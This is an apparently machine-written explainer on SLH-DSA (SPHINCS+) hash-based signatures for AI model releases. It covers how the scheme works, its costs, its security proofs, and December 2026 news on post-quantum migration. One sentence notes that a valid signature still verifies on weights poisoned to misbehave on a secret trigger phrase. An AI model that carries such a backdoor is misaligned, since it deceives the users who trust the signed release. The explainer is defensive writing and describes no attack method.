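# Hash-based signatures (SLH-DSA, formerly SPHINCS+) for signing AI models: how they work and what they cost

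## What a signature on a model proves, and why the algorithm has to change

A digital signature is data distributed with a file that lets anyone check who issued the file and whether it has changed. Software publishers have signed their releases for decades, and some publishers of AI models now do the same, signing the weights, tokenizer, configuration and any other files in the release. Each of these files is called a model artefact.

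SLH-DSA is one algorithm for producing such signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in August 2024 as FIPS 205, based on the SPHINCS+ design. Its security depends only on hash functions, which nearly every other signature scheme also needs. But a signature under the 2024 standard takes up roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, and requires far more computation to produce.

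### Keys, signing and forgery

A signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signing algorithm takes the private key and a message and outputs a signature. The verification algorithm takes the public key, the message and the signature and outputs yes or no. Computing the public key from the private key is easy, but the reverse should be infeasible, so a user who can verify a model can't use the public key to sign one.

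A forgery is a message and a signature that pass verification under a publisher's public key even though the publisher never signed that message. An attacker might work out the private key from the public one, which would let him sign anything, or find a way to produce a single valid signature without the private key. By the strict standard cryptographers use, the attacker succeeds even if the forged message is gibberish, and even if he first had the signer sign many other messages of his choosing. A publisher of open models is close to that situation, since every release gives attackers another signed message to study.

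Verification ties a file to a key, and a certificate usually ties the key to a publisher. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that the user's software trusts from the start. Proof of the publisher's identity therefore depends on every signature in this chain, including the ones the publisher did not make.

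### What a valid signature does and does not prove

A publisher signs a manifest, a list of the model's files with a fingerprint of each. If the signature verifies and the fingerprints match, the user's files are byte for byte the ones that the holder of the key signed, whether they came from the publisher's own server, a model hub or a colleague's disk. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can still delete it, so signing protects only users who verify signatures and reject unsigned files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, describes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated", which is right only for those users.

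The signature establishes only the model's origin and integrity. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data. If someone poisoned the training data so that the model misbehaves on a secret trigger phrase, the publisher's signature on the poisoned weights still verifies. The signature also doesn't protect against an insider who swaps the weights after training and before signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

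Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as what it scored on a benchmark or which inputs they trained it on. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since. The statement can still be false, and a user who discovers this can respond by trusting that publisher less in future.

Three practical limits follow from the definition. A signature remains valid after the publisher withdraws that version of the model, so an attacker can offer users an old, flawed release as if it were current. Any change to the weights invalidates the signature, so anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model has to create a new signature for the result. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits, but this protection is limited. Signing stops a stranger from passing off their own model as the work of a publisher who signs everything, but it doesn't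 stop them from removing the signature from that publisher's model and signing the files as their own.

### Hash functions and their three properties

The fingerprints in a manifest come from a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, the most widely used, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a one-line configuration file or a 100-gigabyte weight file. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest, in no predictable pattern.

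Since there are far more possible files than digests, different files with the same digest must exist. Security depends on how hard it is to find them. For a hash function H with n-bit output and no weakness of its own, an attacker can do no better than trial and error:

| Property | What the attacker has | What he must find | Trials needed | For SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | a digest y | any x with H(x) = y | about 2^n | 2^256 |
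| Second-preimage resistance | an input x | a different x′ with H(x′) = H(x) | about 2^n | 2^256 |
| Collision resistance | nothing | any two different inputs with equal digests | about 2^(n/2) | 2^128 |

Collisions are much easier to find because the attacker can match any output with any other. Hashing q inputs gives him about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so he can expect a collision once q is about 2^(n/2). The same arithmetic makes a shared birthday more likely than not in a group of only 23 people.

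Each property guards against a different attack on a model. To replace the weights under an existing signature, an attacker needs a second preimage, in this case a malicious file with the same digest that the publisher already signed. A collision helps an attacker who can influence a file before the publisher signs it. The attacker prepares a harmless adapter (a small add-on to the weights) and a harmful one with the same digest, submits the harmless one, and later distributes the harmful one under the same signature. Preimage resistance matters less to the manifest than to SLH-DSA itself, where the secret parts of the key are inputs to a hash function and the attacker sees only the outputs.

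### Three families of signature algorithm

RSA and elliptic-curve signatures secure most of today's software and websites. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes, and elliptic-curve signatures rely on the difficulty of finding how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. Lattice signatures, chiefly NIST's ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a grid of several hundred dimensions or more. Hash-based signatures, including SLH-DSA, rely on the properties in the table above.

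The long-standing reason to replace RSA and elliptic curves is an algorithm for quantum computers that Peter Shor published in 1994. For RSA, it starts with the public number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and a number a that has no factor in common with N. The remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by N repeat with period r, the smallest exponent for which a^r leaves remainder 1. If r is even, N divides the product (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1), and usually each bracket is then divisible by one of the primes. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, so r = 4 and a^(r/2) = 49. The brackets are 48 and 50, and their greatest common divisors with 15 are 3 and 5.

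Finding r is the hard step, and no publicly known method does it quickly on an ordinary computer when N has 2048 bits. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers for many exponents in superposition and extract the period r in a number of steps that grows only as a small power of the length of N. A variant of the procedure recovers an elliptic-curve private key. Hash functions have no comparable period to find, and nobody knows of one in the lattice problems that Shor's method could use.

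No publicly known quantum computer is nearly large enough for this, so most organisations planned to migrate over many years to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand a quantum computer of that size.

### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026), the US intelligence agency that sets the cryptographic rules for systems handling classified information, told the owners, operators and vendors of those systems to "immediately accelerate" their transition to post-quantum cryptography. It cited quantum computers and, as a new reason, AI companies' disclosure of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

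*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) summarises the accompanying advisory, which calls for operators to inventory their public-key algorithms, modernise their certificate systems and deal with equipment they cannot patch. The advisory came 30 days before a rule that new acquisitions for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An executive order earlier in the year had already brought the federal deadline for the whole transition forward from 2035 to 2030.

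The NSA also issued a calmer joint statement that day with the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, in which they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the push in a statement of their own. NIST followed a day later with a short notice that gave no algorithm names or technical detail, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

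On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers Anthropic published on 30 November. Both companies had previously allowed several years to migrate their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

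Working from outside the agency, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded on the day of the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves (P-256 and the Curve25519 family) are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) argued mainly from the inventory instructions. The NSA asks operators to look in particular for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, for EdDSA (the signature type that includes Ed25519) and for pairing-based schemes, most of which also work in groups of about 256 bits. The examples don't include RSA, and the agency accepts 3072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for root keys. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since nobody had announced the large advance in quantum hardware that a quantum attack would need.

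Ryan Hurst, a security engineer with experience of such migrations, read the same list with less confidence. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3072 bits, so he would expect those choices in the advisory with or without a new attack. This makes the inventory list much weaker evidence of one, because the NSA framed it as algorithms missing from its approved suites, and P-256 and Ed25519 were already missing. It is harder to explain why the advisory tolerates 2048-bit RSA for some legacy uses, since by the usual estimates that takes about 2^112 steps to break, fewer than the 2^128 for P-256.

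Later reporting favours Valsorda, at least on which family of algorithms is affected. On 8 December, Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relayed a New York Times account, based on unnamed sources, of a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography. According to that account, Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and OpenAI had replicated it in November. Whether the vulnerability extends beyond 256-bit curves matters a good deal to anyone relying on P-384 in the meantime. In a post that Tsai quoted, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

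The dispute makes little difference to a publisher choosing a signature algorithm. Valsorda and Hurst agree on moving to post-quantum algorithms soon, and for signatures both mean ML-DSA, because it is the NSA's general-purpose choice. SLH-DSA is the other post-quantum signature standard that NIST issued in 2024.

### Why an old key is dangerous after its algorithm breaks

Encryption is the more urgent problem because an attacker can record traffic protected by a weak algorithm today and decrypt it when the means arrive. Signatures don't carry this risk. A user who verified a model in 2026, while the algorithm was sound, and kept the files safe is unaffected if the algorithm is broken in 2030. This is why both Valsorda and Hurst put key exchange first, though Valsorda adds that post-quantum signatures have moved from "a later thing to a now thing".

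The danger is in relying on signatures verified after the algorithm is broken. The publisher's key for checking signatures is public, and an attacker who can derive the private key from it can sign any file he likes. His signatures are mathematically as valid as the publisher's. Dates in the files don't help, because he can write 2026 into a file that he signs in 2030. Only independent evidence that a signature existed before the break, such as an entry in a public log that is still trustworthy, can distinguish genuine signatures from forged ones.

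Models are exposed to this because they stay in use for years. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was still among the most downloaded on Hugging Face in 2025. Suppose a hospital adopts a model in 2026, validates it for one clinical task and has its software check the publisher's elliptic-curve signature each time a new server fetches the files. An attacker who obtains the signing key in 2030 and controls a mirror could alter the weights, write a new manifest and sign it. The check would pass, and the hospital would be worse off than with no check because its staff would have a reason to trust the altered files.

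Signing new releases with a better algorithm does not fix this vulnerability. As Hurst observed of certificate roots, every client that still trusts the old root is exposed, "including the ones that already trust its replacement". The publisher has to re-sign the older models from known good copies, and users' software has to stop accepting the old key. That second step is slow. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA document estimating that full deployment of new cryptography across national security systems can take 20 years or more. Some equipment cannot make the change at all. Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors how a device could switch the algorithm it uses to verify its firmware, because the switch may require replacing the board.

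## How SLH-DSA builds a signature from hash values

SLH-DSA combines several older signature schemes, each of which fixes a flaw in the one before it. The oldest can sign only one message per key, and most of the later additions overcome that limit without making the signer keep records.

### Lamport's one-time signature

Around 1975, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that he had been trying to find a way to construct a digital signature for a document. Lamport proposed one immediately, as he recalls in a note on his report *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (1979).

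To sign one bit, the signer first picks two random secrets, s₀ and s₁, and publishes their hashes, H(s₀) and H(s₁). He signs a 0 by revealing s₀ and a 1 by revealing s₁. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published hash. An attacker who wants to turn a signed 0 into a 1 has only H(s₁), so he would have to find a preimage of it.

For a longer message, the signer computes a SHA-256 digest and signs each of its 256 bits with a separate pair of secrets. This requires 512 secrets, a 16-kilobyte public key and an 8-kilobyte signature. Lamport estimated that his scheme would need perhaps 64 bits of published key per signed bit, and even then he did not think it very practical. With SHA-256, it needs 512 bits of published key per signed bit.

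A Lamport key is safe for only one message, which is a bigger problem than its size. If a signer uses the same key for the two-bit messages 00 and 11, the two signatures together reveal all four secrets, and anyone can then sign 01 and 10. With longer messages, an attacker obtains both secrets at every position where the messages differ. The signer therefore needs a new public key for each message, and users need a trustworthy way to obtain each new key.

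### Winternitz chains

In 1979 Robert Winternitz suggested a way to sign several bits with one secret. The signer applies a hash function F repeatedly to a secret s, giving the chain s, F(s), F(F(s)) and so on, and publishes the value after 15 steps. To sign a number d from 0 to 15, the signer reveals the value after d steps. The verifier applies F another 15 − d times and checks that the result matches the published value. One revealed value signs four bits, whereas Lamport's scheme needs four values.

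Chains alone are insecure because anyone can hash forwards. An attacker who sees the value for 9 can compute the values for 10 to 15. He can't go backwards, so the signer adds a checksum that falls whenever a message digit rises. The checksum is the sum of 15 − d over all message digits d. The signer writes it in base 16 and signs its digits with further chains.

Take the one-byte message 0x94, whose base-16 digits are 9 and 4. The checksum is (15 − 9) + (15 − 4) = 17, which is 11 in base 16, so its digits are 1 and 1. The signer needs four chains, with secrets s₁ to s₄. An attacker who wants to change the first digit from 9 to 10 has to sign 0xA4, and the checksum for that message is 5 + 11 = 16, with digits 1 and 0:

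| Chain | Digit for 0x94 | Value in the signature | Digit for 0xA4 | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message digit 1 | 9 | s₁ hashed 9 times | 10 | hash once more |
| Message digit 2 | 4 | s₂ hashed 4 times | 4 | copy the value |
| Checksum digit 1 | 1 | s₃ hashed once | 1 | copy the value |
| Checksum digit 2 | 1 | s₄ hashed once | 0 | find s₄ from F(s₄) |

The last row requires inverting the hash function, and so does every other change, because at least one digit always falls and the attacker has to go backwards on that digit's chain. If no message digit falls and at least one rises, the checksum gets smaller, and a smaller number must have at least one smaller digit.

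This protection also lasts for only one message. If the signer uses the same four chains for 0x3C, the message digits are 3 and 12, and the checksum is 15, written as digits 0 and 15. An attacker with both signatures can start each chain from the lower of its two revealed steps, which are 3, 4, 0 and 1. The attacker can then sign 0x84, which has message digits 8 and 4 and checksum digits 1 and 2. Together, the two signatures let the attacker sign 145 of the remaining 254 one-byte messages, though either signature alone would have allowed no forgeries.

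WOTS+, the version used in SLH-DSA, works the same way with more chains. In the parameter set 128s, every hash value is 16 bytes, and a WOTS+ key signs one such value, or 32 base-16 digits. The checksum can be as large as 32 × 15 = 480, which takes three more digits, so there are 35 chains.

The "+" refers to a change in how each step hashes its input. In SPHINCS, the 2015 ancestor of SLH-DSA, the signer combined the input with a public random mask before hashing it. SLH-DSA replaces the mask with two extra inputs to F: the key pair's public seed and an address that identifies the chain and the step within it.

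The signer also hashes the 35 end values together into a single 16-byte WOTS+ public key. A verifier can compute this key by finishing the chains from the signature, so he does not need to receive it. He then needs a way to check that the computed key is genuine.

### Merkle trees, and why the signer has to keep a record

Ralph Merkle devised the solution in 1979 and described it in *A Certified Digital Signature* (1990). The signer generates many one-time keys in advance and combines them into a binary tree of hashes. Only the value at the top, the root, has to reach users.

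With eight one-time public keys, K0 to K7, the signer first hashes neighbouring keys in pairs. He then hashes the four results in pairs, and the two results of that step together:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Root | H(N0123, N4567) |
| 2 | N0123 = H(N01, N23), N4567 = H(N45, N67) |
| 1 | N01 = H(K0, K1), N23 = H(K2, K3), N45 = H(K4, K5), N67 = H(K6, K7) |
| Leaves | K0, K1, K2, K3, K4, K5, K6, K7 |

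Suppose the signer signs a message with K2. He attaches K3, N01 and N4567, which are the siblings of K2 and of the nodes between it and the root. This list is called the authentication path. The verifier computes K2 from the WOTS+ signature, hashes it with K3 to get N23, hashes N01 with N23 to get N0123, and hashes that with N4567. If the result equals the root the verifier already trusts, K2 is one of the signer's keys. To pass off his own key, an attacker would have to find a second preimage for one of the genuine nodes.

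The authentication path has one value per level, so a tree with a million keys needs a path of only 20 values. A Merkle tree whose leaves are WOTS+ public keys is called an XMSS (eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) tree. An XMSS signature consists of a WOTS+ signature and an authentication path.

The signer can now sign many messages under one short public key but must never use a leaf twice. Signers usually take the leaves from left to right and store the number of the next free one, so the private key changes with every signature. Bernstein, Hopwood and colleagues (2015) warned in *SPHINCS* that security "disintegrates" if this update fails, for example when someone copies the key to a second device or restores it from a backup.

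Both are normal practice on servers. A model publisher might sign a release on Tuesday with leaf 41, lose the disk on Wednesday, restore Monday's backup and sign the next release with leaf 41 again. Both signatures verify, so nothing looks wrong. Anyone who downloaded the two releases can try to combine the signatures, as in the example with 0x94 and 0x3C. Standards exist for such schemes, and they suit signers who can reliably keep the record inside dedicated hardware.

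### How SPHINCS removed the record

A signer who keeps no record of used leaves could choose one at random for each signature, but the tree would have to be enormous to make repeats unlikely. With a million leaves, a repeat is more likely than not after about 1,200 signatures. A single tree large enough to make the chance of a repeat negligible is infeasible, because the signer has to compute every leaf to get the root.

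The cryptographer Oded Goldreich found a way around this in the 1980s. In his scheme, every node of the tree is a one-time key pair. The signer uses each key above the bottom level to sign the public keys of its two children, and the bottom keys to sign messages. The root's public key does not depend on anything below it, so the signer can publish it without computing the rest of the tree. All the keys are derived from a secret seed, and for each signature the signer generates only those on the path from the chosen leaf to the root, along with their siblings.

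A tree of this kind can have 2^256 leaves. The signer hashes the message and uses the digest as the leaf number, so two messages get the same leaf only if their digests collide. But each signature has to include a one-time signature for each of the 256 levels, and Bernstein and colleagues put the total at more than a megabyte even after some optimisation. That would add little to the size of a large model, but they were considering web pages and operating-system updates, and half the packages in the Debian system they looked at were smaller than 0.08 megabytes.

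Bernstein and colleagues reduced the signature to 41 kilobytes by replacing the one-time key at each leaf with a few-time key and cutting the tree's height from 256 levels to 60. A few-time key stays secure if the signer happens to use it for several messages, so an occasional repeat no longer breaks the scheme and the tree can be much smaller.

SPHINCS also groups its 60 levels into twelve layers of XMSS trees, each tree five levels high with 32 leaves. The signer uses the WOTS+ keys in one layer to sign the roots of the trees in the layer below. A signature therefore contains twelve one-time signatures, whereas Goldreich's design would need 60 because it has one between every level and the next. This tree of trees is called a hypertree. It makes the signature smaller, but the signer does more work because he has to build one complete tree in every layer.

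A WOTS+ key must not sign two different messages, but it can safely sign the same message repeatedly. The keys near the top of the hypertree are used in many signatures, and each always signs the root of the same tree in the layer below. The signer derives that whole tree from the seed, so the root and the WOTS+ signature on it are identical every time, and repeating the signature reveals nothing new. A hardware error that changed the root would be dangerous because the key would then sign a second message, and attackers can try to provoke such an error.

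In the same way, each WOTS+ key in the lowest layer signs only the public key of the few-time key beneath it. Only the few-time keys sign data that depends on the message.

### FORS and the effect of using a key again

The few-time scheme in SLH-DSA is FORS (forest of random subsets). It derives from HORS, in which the signer has a large set of secrets, publishes the hash of each, and reveals the few secrets that the message digest selects. With the sizes used in SPHINCS, HORS would have put a 2-megabyte public key into every signature. Bernstein and colleagues' variant, HORST, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, which reduces that part of the signature to 16 kilobytes.

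FORS uses a separate tree for each piece of the digest. In 128s, a FORS key has 14 trees of height 12, each with 2^12 = 4,096 secrets, for a total of 57,344. The leaves of a tree are the hashes of its secrets, and the signer hashes the 14 roots together to get the FORS public key. To sign a 168-bit digest, the signer splits it into 14 numbers of 12 bits, uses each number to pick one secret from the corresponding tree, and reveals that secret with its authentication path.

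FORS uses a separate tree for each piece of the digest, which limits how an attacker can reuse revealed secrets. A secret from the third tree works only for the third piece. In HORST, all the pieces select from the same set, so a secret revealed for one piece can be used for any other.

*Smaller Sphincs+* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2024) describes how a forger could exploit repeated use of a FORS key. The forger collects valid signatures, then hashes candidate messages until one produces a digest that selects a FORS key used in those signatures and 14 of its secrets that the signer has already revealed. The collected signatures also contain the authentication paths and hypertree signature for that key, so the forger can copy them along with the secrets to assemble the forgery.

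After one signature, the forger knows one of the 4,096 secrets in each of the 14 trees. A random digest selects only those known secrets with probability (1/4096)^14 = 2^−168. If the signer has used the key twice, the forger knows two secrets in nearly every tree, and the probability rises to about 2^−154. It is about 2^−140 after four signatures and about 2^−126 after eight. Each doubling of the number of signatures makes the forger's search about 2^14 times easier, so security falls gradually instead of collapsing suddenly as it does with WOTS+. Quarkslab's *SLHDSA*, a security company's guide to the standard, quotes the SPHINCS+ designers describing their few-time keys as good for about ten signatures.

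These probabilities assume that the digest has already selected the right FORS key. To get the overall chance p that one candidate message succeeds, Fluhrer and Dang average over the number of times g that the signer has used the key it selects:

p = Σ (λ^g · e^(−λ) / g!) · (1 − (1 − 1/t)^g)^k, for g = 0, 1, 2, …

Each tree has t secrets and there are k trees. For 128s, t = 4,096 and k = 14. λ is the average number of signatures per FORS key, or total signatures divided by total FORS keys. The first factor is the probability that the signer has used a given FORS key exactly g times, and the second is the probability that those g signatures revealed all the secrets the forger needs.

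A key pair for 128s has 2^63 FORS keys, and NIST designed it for up to 2^64 signatures. At that limit, λ is 2 and p is about 2^−134, so assembling a forgery from copied values still takes more work than the 2^128 trials needed to find a preimage of a 16-byte hash value. A signer making ten billion signatures a second would take more than 58 years to reach the limit. For a publisher who signs a million times, λ is about 2^−43 and p is about 2^−211, and the chance of using any FORS key twice is about one in 17 million.

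### From SPHINCS to FIPS 205

NIST started its competition for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and received 82 submissions. One was SPHINCS+, a refinement of SPHINCS that uses FORS instead of HORST. After three rounds of evaluation, NIST chose SPHINCS+ as one of the first four algorithms to standardise, and specified it in FIPS 205, the *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024).

SPHINCS+ also changed how the signer chooses the leaf. In SPHINCS, the signer derived the leaf number from a secret and included it in the signature, and the verifier could not check that it belonged to that message. A forger could therefore pick the leaf for which they had the most signatures and target it in every attempt. In SPHINCS+, the leaf number is part of the message digest, so each message the forger tries determines which leaf they must use.

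NIST made further changes. It approved only 12 of the 36 submitted parameter sets, added the public seed to the function that generates the secrets, and replaced SHA-256 with SHA-512 in parts of the stronger sets after cryptographers found weaknesses. It also changed how the signer reads the leaf number from the digest.

As a result, signatures made by SPHINCS+ software from the competition period do not verify as SLH-DSA signatures, so a publisher should check that a tool implements FIPS 205 and not just "SPHINCS+". The WOTS+ and XMSS components inside SLH-DSA also differ from the schemes of the same names in the earlier standards for stateful signatures, and NIST does not approve the SLH-DSA versions for use on their own.

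### How one seed generates every secret

The 2^63 FORS keys of a 128s key pair contain about 2^79 secrets, and the WOTS+ keys add more. The signer stores none of them, but recomputes each one when needed by hashing a 16-byte random value, SK.seed, with the public seed and a 32-byte address.

The address gives a value's layer, its tree within that layer, what kind of value it is, and its place within the tree. To get the secret at the start of chain 5 of WOTS+ key 300 in tree 7 of layer 2, the signer hashes the two seeds with an address containing those numbers. The same address always gives the same secret, and knowing one secret doesn't help an attacker compute any other. Anyone who obtains SK.seed can compute all of them.

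Every later hash in the chains and trees also takes an address as input, together with the public seed. Within a key pair, no two of these hashes use the same address, and different key pairs have different public seeds, so an attacker can't test one guess against many hash values at once.

To generate a key pair, the signer draws three random 16-byte values. SK.seed and SK.prf are secret, and he uses SK.prf for hashing messages. The third, PK.seed, is public. He then computes the 512 WOTS+ public keys of the hypertree's single top tree and combines them into its root, PK.root. He doesn't need any of the lower trees yet, since he will sign their roots with the top tree's keys when he needs them for a signature.

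The public key consists of PK.seed and PK.root, so it is only 32 bytes long. The private key is 64 bytes because it holds copies of both public values alongside the two secret ones. The private key never changes, so the publisher can back it up, restore it or use it on two servers without the danger this would pose with a plain XMSS tree.

### Signing a manifest with 128s

The signer first puts two zero bytes in front of the manifest, which mark it as a message signed directly, with no extra context. He then computes a 16-byte randomizer, R, from SK.prf, the prefixed manifest and, by default, 16 fresh random bytes. On devices with no source of randomness, the standard allows him to use PK.seed in place of the fresh bytes, and signing the same manifest again then produces the same signature.

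Next he hashes R, PK.seed, PK.root and the manifest into a 30-byte digest. The signature includes R, so anyone can repeat this calculation, but nobody can predict R before the signer produces it. If R were predictable, someone who could submit files for signing might search in advance for many messages that lead to the same FORS key, or for two messages with the same digest. R does not protect the digests inside the manifest in this way, because the publisher computes those with an ordinary hash function.

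The signer divides the 30 bytes into three parts:

| Part of the digest | Bits used | What they select |
|---|---|---|
| First 21 bytes | all 168 | one secret in each of the 14 FORS trees |
| Next 7 bytes | the last 54 of 56 | one of the 2^54 XMSS trees in the lowest layer |
| Last 2 bytes | the last 9 of 16 | one of the 512 WOTS+ keys in that tree, and the FORS key beneath it |

The 9 leftover bits have no function. NIST rounded each part up to whole bytes to make the standard easier to implement.

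The signer now signs the first 21 bytes with the selected FORS key. For each of the 14 trees, the signature includes the selected secret and an authentication path of 12 values. The signer also computes the FORS public key for the next step.

The signer completes the signature using the hypertree, which consists of XMSS trees of height 9 arranged in 7 layers. In the lowest layer, the signer uses the selected WOTS+ key to sign the FORS public key, adds the authentication path of 9 values, and computes the root of the tree. The signer then signs this root with a key from a tree in the layer above, computes that tree's root, and repeats the process until the sixth tree's root is signed with a key from the top tree.

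The tree number determines which WOTS+ key the signer uses in each higher layer. Its 54 bits form six groups of nine. The last group gives the key's position in the second layer's tree, the group before it gives the position in the third, and so on up to the first group, which gives the position in the top layer. The top layer has only one tree, so no bits are needed to identify it. For example, if the last group is 000000101, the signer uses key 5 of the tree in the second layer.

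The finished signature contains R, the FORS signature and the seven XMSS signatures, and is 7,856 bytes long. The signer spends most of his time computing the authentication paths. The nine sibling hashes on each path depend on every leaf in the tree except the one he is using, so he has to generate all 512 WOTS+ keys in each of the seven trees.

DI Management's online guide *SLH-DSA* (2023, last updated June 2026) works through a complete signature from one of NIST's test vectors and provides Python code for the calculations.

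### Verifying the signature

A user who wants to check the manifest needs the signature and the publisher's 32-byte public key. The user's software first checks that the signature has the right length. It then takes R from the signature, computes the 30-byte digest as the signer did, and divides it into the same three parts. These parts identify the secrets and keys the signer should have used.

The software hashes each of the 14 revealed secrets, follows the authentication paths up to 14 roots, and hashes the roots together to get a candidate for the FORS public key. It has nothing to compare this candidate with yet, so it uses the candidate as the message for the WOTS+ signature in the lowest layer. It finishes the 35 chains, hashes their ends into a WOTS+ public key, and follows the authentication path to a candidate for the root of that tree. It repeats this six more times, each time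 using the root from the layer below as the message.

The signature is valid if the seventh root equals PK.root. The only other check in the procedure is on the signature's length.

If someone changes even one character of the manifest, the new digest selects different positions in the FORS trees. The secrets in the signature don't belong at those positions, so the software computes the wrong FORS public key. It then finishes the WOTS+ chains from the wrong steps and gets the wrong root for the lowest tree. The error carries through the remaining layers, and the final comparison fails. Verification is much faster than signing because the software follows one path through each tree without generating the other leaves.

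## What an attacker would have to break

To pass off his own manifest as the publisher's, an attacker needs a signature from which the user's software computes the publisher's PK.root. NIST claims that this is infeasible even for an attacker who has obtained up to 2^64 signatures under the same key on messages he chose. Cryptographers call this property existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA).

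NIST rates the strength of each SLH-DSA parameter set by comparing it with a block cipher (an encryption algorithm such as AES), rather than giving a single number of bits. It claims that forging a signature takes at least as many computing resources as finding the cipher's key, under "any realistic model of computation". The 128-bit sets correspond to AES-128 (security category 1), the 192-bit sets to AES-192 (category 3) and the 256-bit sets to AES-256 (category 5). The claim is about the algorithm, so it doesn't cover a stolen key or a hardware fault during signing.

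### From a forgery to a broken hash function

The evidence for the claim is a reduction, a proof that anyone able to forge signatures could use the same method to break one of the underlying functions. *Recovering the tight security proof of SPHINCS+* (Hülsing and Kudinov, 2022) works through the possible kinds of forgery one at a time.

Suppose a forger presents a valid 128s signature on a new manifest. If earlier signatures happened to reveal all 14 FORS secrets that the manifest selects, the forger only had to copy them. Otherwise the forged signature contains at least one secret that the publisher never revealed.

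Hashing that secret gives a value to compare with the genuine leaf at the same position. If the two are equal, the forger has found a preimage of the leaf. If they differ, he started from a false value and still arrived at the genuine PK.root, so at some step on the way up, a false input must have hashed to the genuine output. This may happen in a tree, or where the signer hashes the 14 FORS roots or the 35 chain ends together. In either case, the false input is a second preimage.

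The false values can also lead to a genuine WOTS+ key, if the forger has produced a valid one-time signature on a value that the key never signed. Because of the checksum, the forger must have worked backwards along at least one hash chain, which again requires finding a preimage or a second preimage.

All this assumes the secrets are random, but the signer derives them from SK.seed. Hülsing and Kudinov therefore begin by replacing every derived secret and the randomizer R with truly random values. If the forger then succeeds less often, his method can distinguish the derived values from random ones.

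| What the forger manages to do | What has failed | Trials for 128s on ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish the derived secrets from random values | the function that derives them | 2^128, by guessing SK.seed |
| Distinguish R from a random value | the function that derives R | 2^128, by guessing SK.prf |
| Find a manifest that selects only revealed FORS secrets | nothing, the forger was lucky | 2^134 after 2^64 signatures |
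| Find an unrevealed FORS secret or go backwards on a chain | preimage resistance | 2^128 |
| Join false values to the genuine tree | second-preimage resistance | 2^128 |

The forger's chance of success is at most the sum of the chances of these events, apart from small constant factors. The trial counts assume that the hash function has no weakness of its own, and no reduction can prove that assumption.

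### What the addresses prevent

A 128s key pair contains an enormous number of hash values, and a forger needs to match only one of them. Without countermeasures, this would greatly reduce the computation needed to find a match.

A forger could, for example, generate his own FORS key and use its secrets to sign any manifest. The signature would verify only if his FORS public key matched one that the publisher's WOTS+ keys had already signed. Anyone can compute one such public key from each published signature. If the hash function took only the 14 roots as input, the forger could compare each trial with all the genuine keys at once. After a million signatures he would need about 2^108 trials instead of 2^128, and at the limit of 2^64 signatures only about 2^65. He would then need about 2^63 more trials to find a variant of his manifest whose digest selects the matching key.

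The address stops this because it includes the position of the FORS key. The forger has to choose a position before computing the hash, and the result is useless at any other position.

The function that derives the secrets takes the public seed as an input, so its outputs differ between key pairs. Without the public seed, an attacker could test one guess at SK.seed against the keys of many publishers.

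### The error in the first proof

The SPHINCS+ designers published a security proof in 2019 that was tight, meaning that a forger's chance of success is hardly greater than the chance of breaking the hash function. If a proof is loose by a factor of 2^40 and the hash function takes 2^128 steps to break, the proof guarantees only that breaking the signature scheme takes 2^88 steps.

In 2020 Mikhail Kudinov, Evgeniy Kiktenko and Aleksey Fedorov found an error in the part of the proof about WOTS+ chains. Suppose the signer reveals y = F(x), and a forger then finds an input that hashes to y. The designers argued that this input would probably differ from x, making it a second preimage. This argument doesn't hold when x is itself an output of F, as every value in a chain after the first is.

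Nobody turned the error into an attack. An older, looser proof was still valid, but it was too loose to support the parameter sets.

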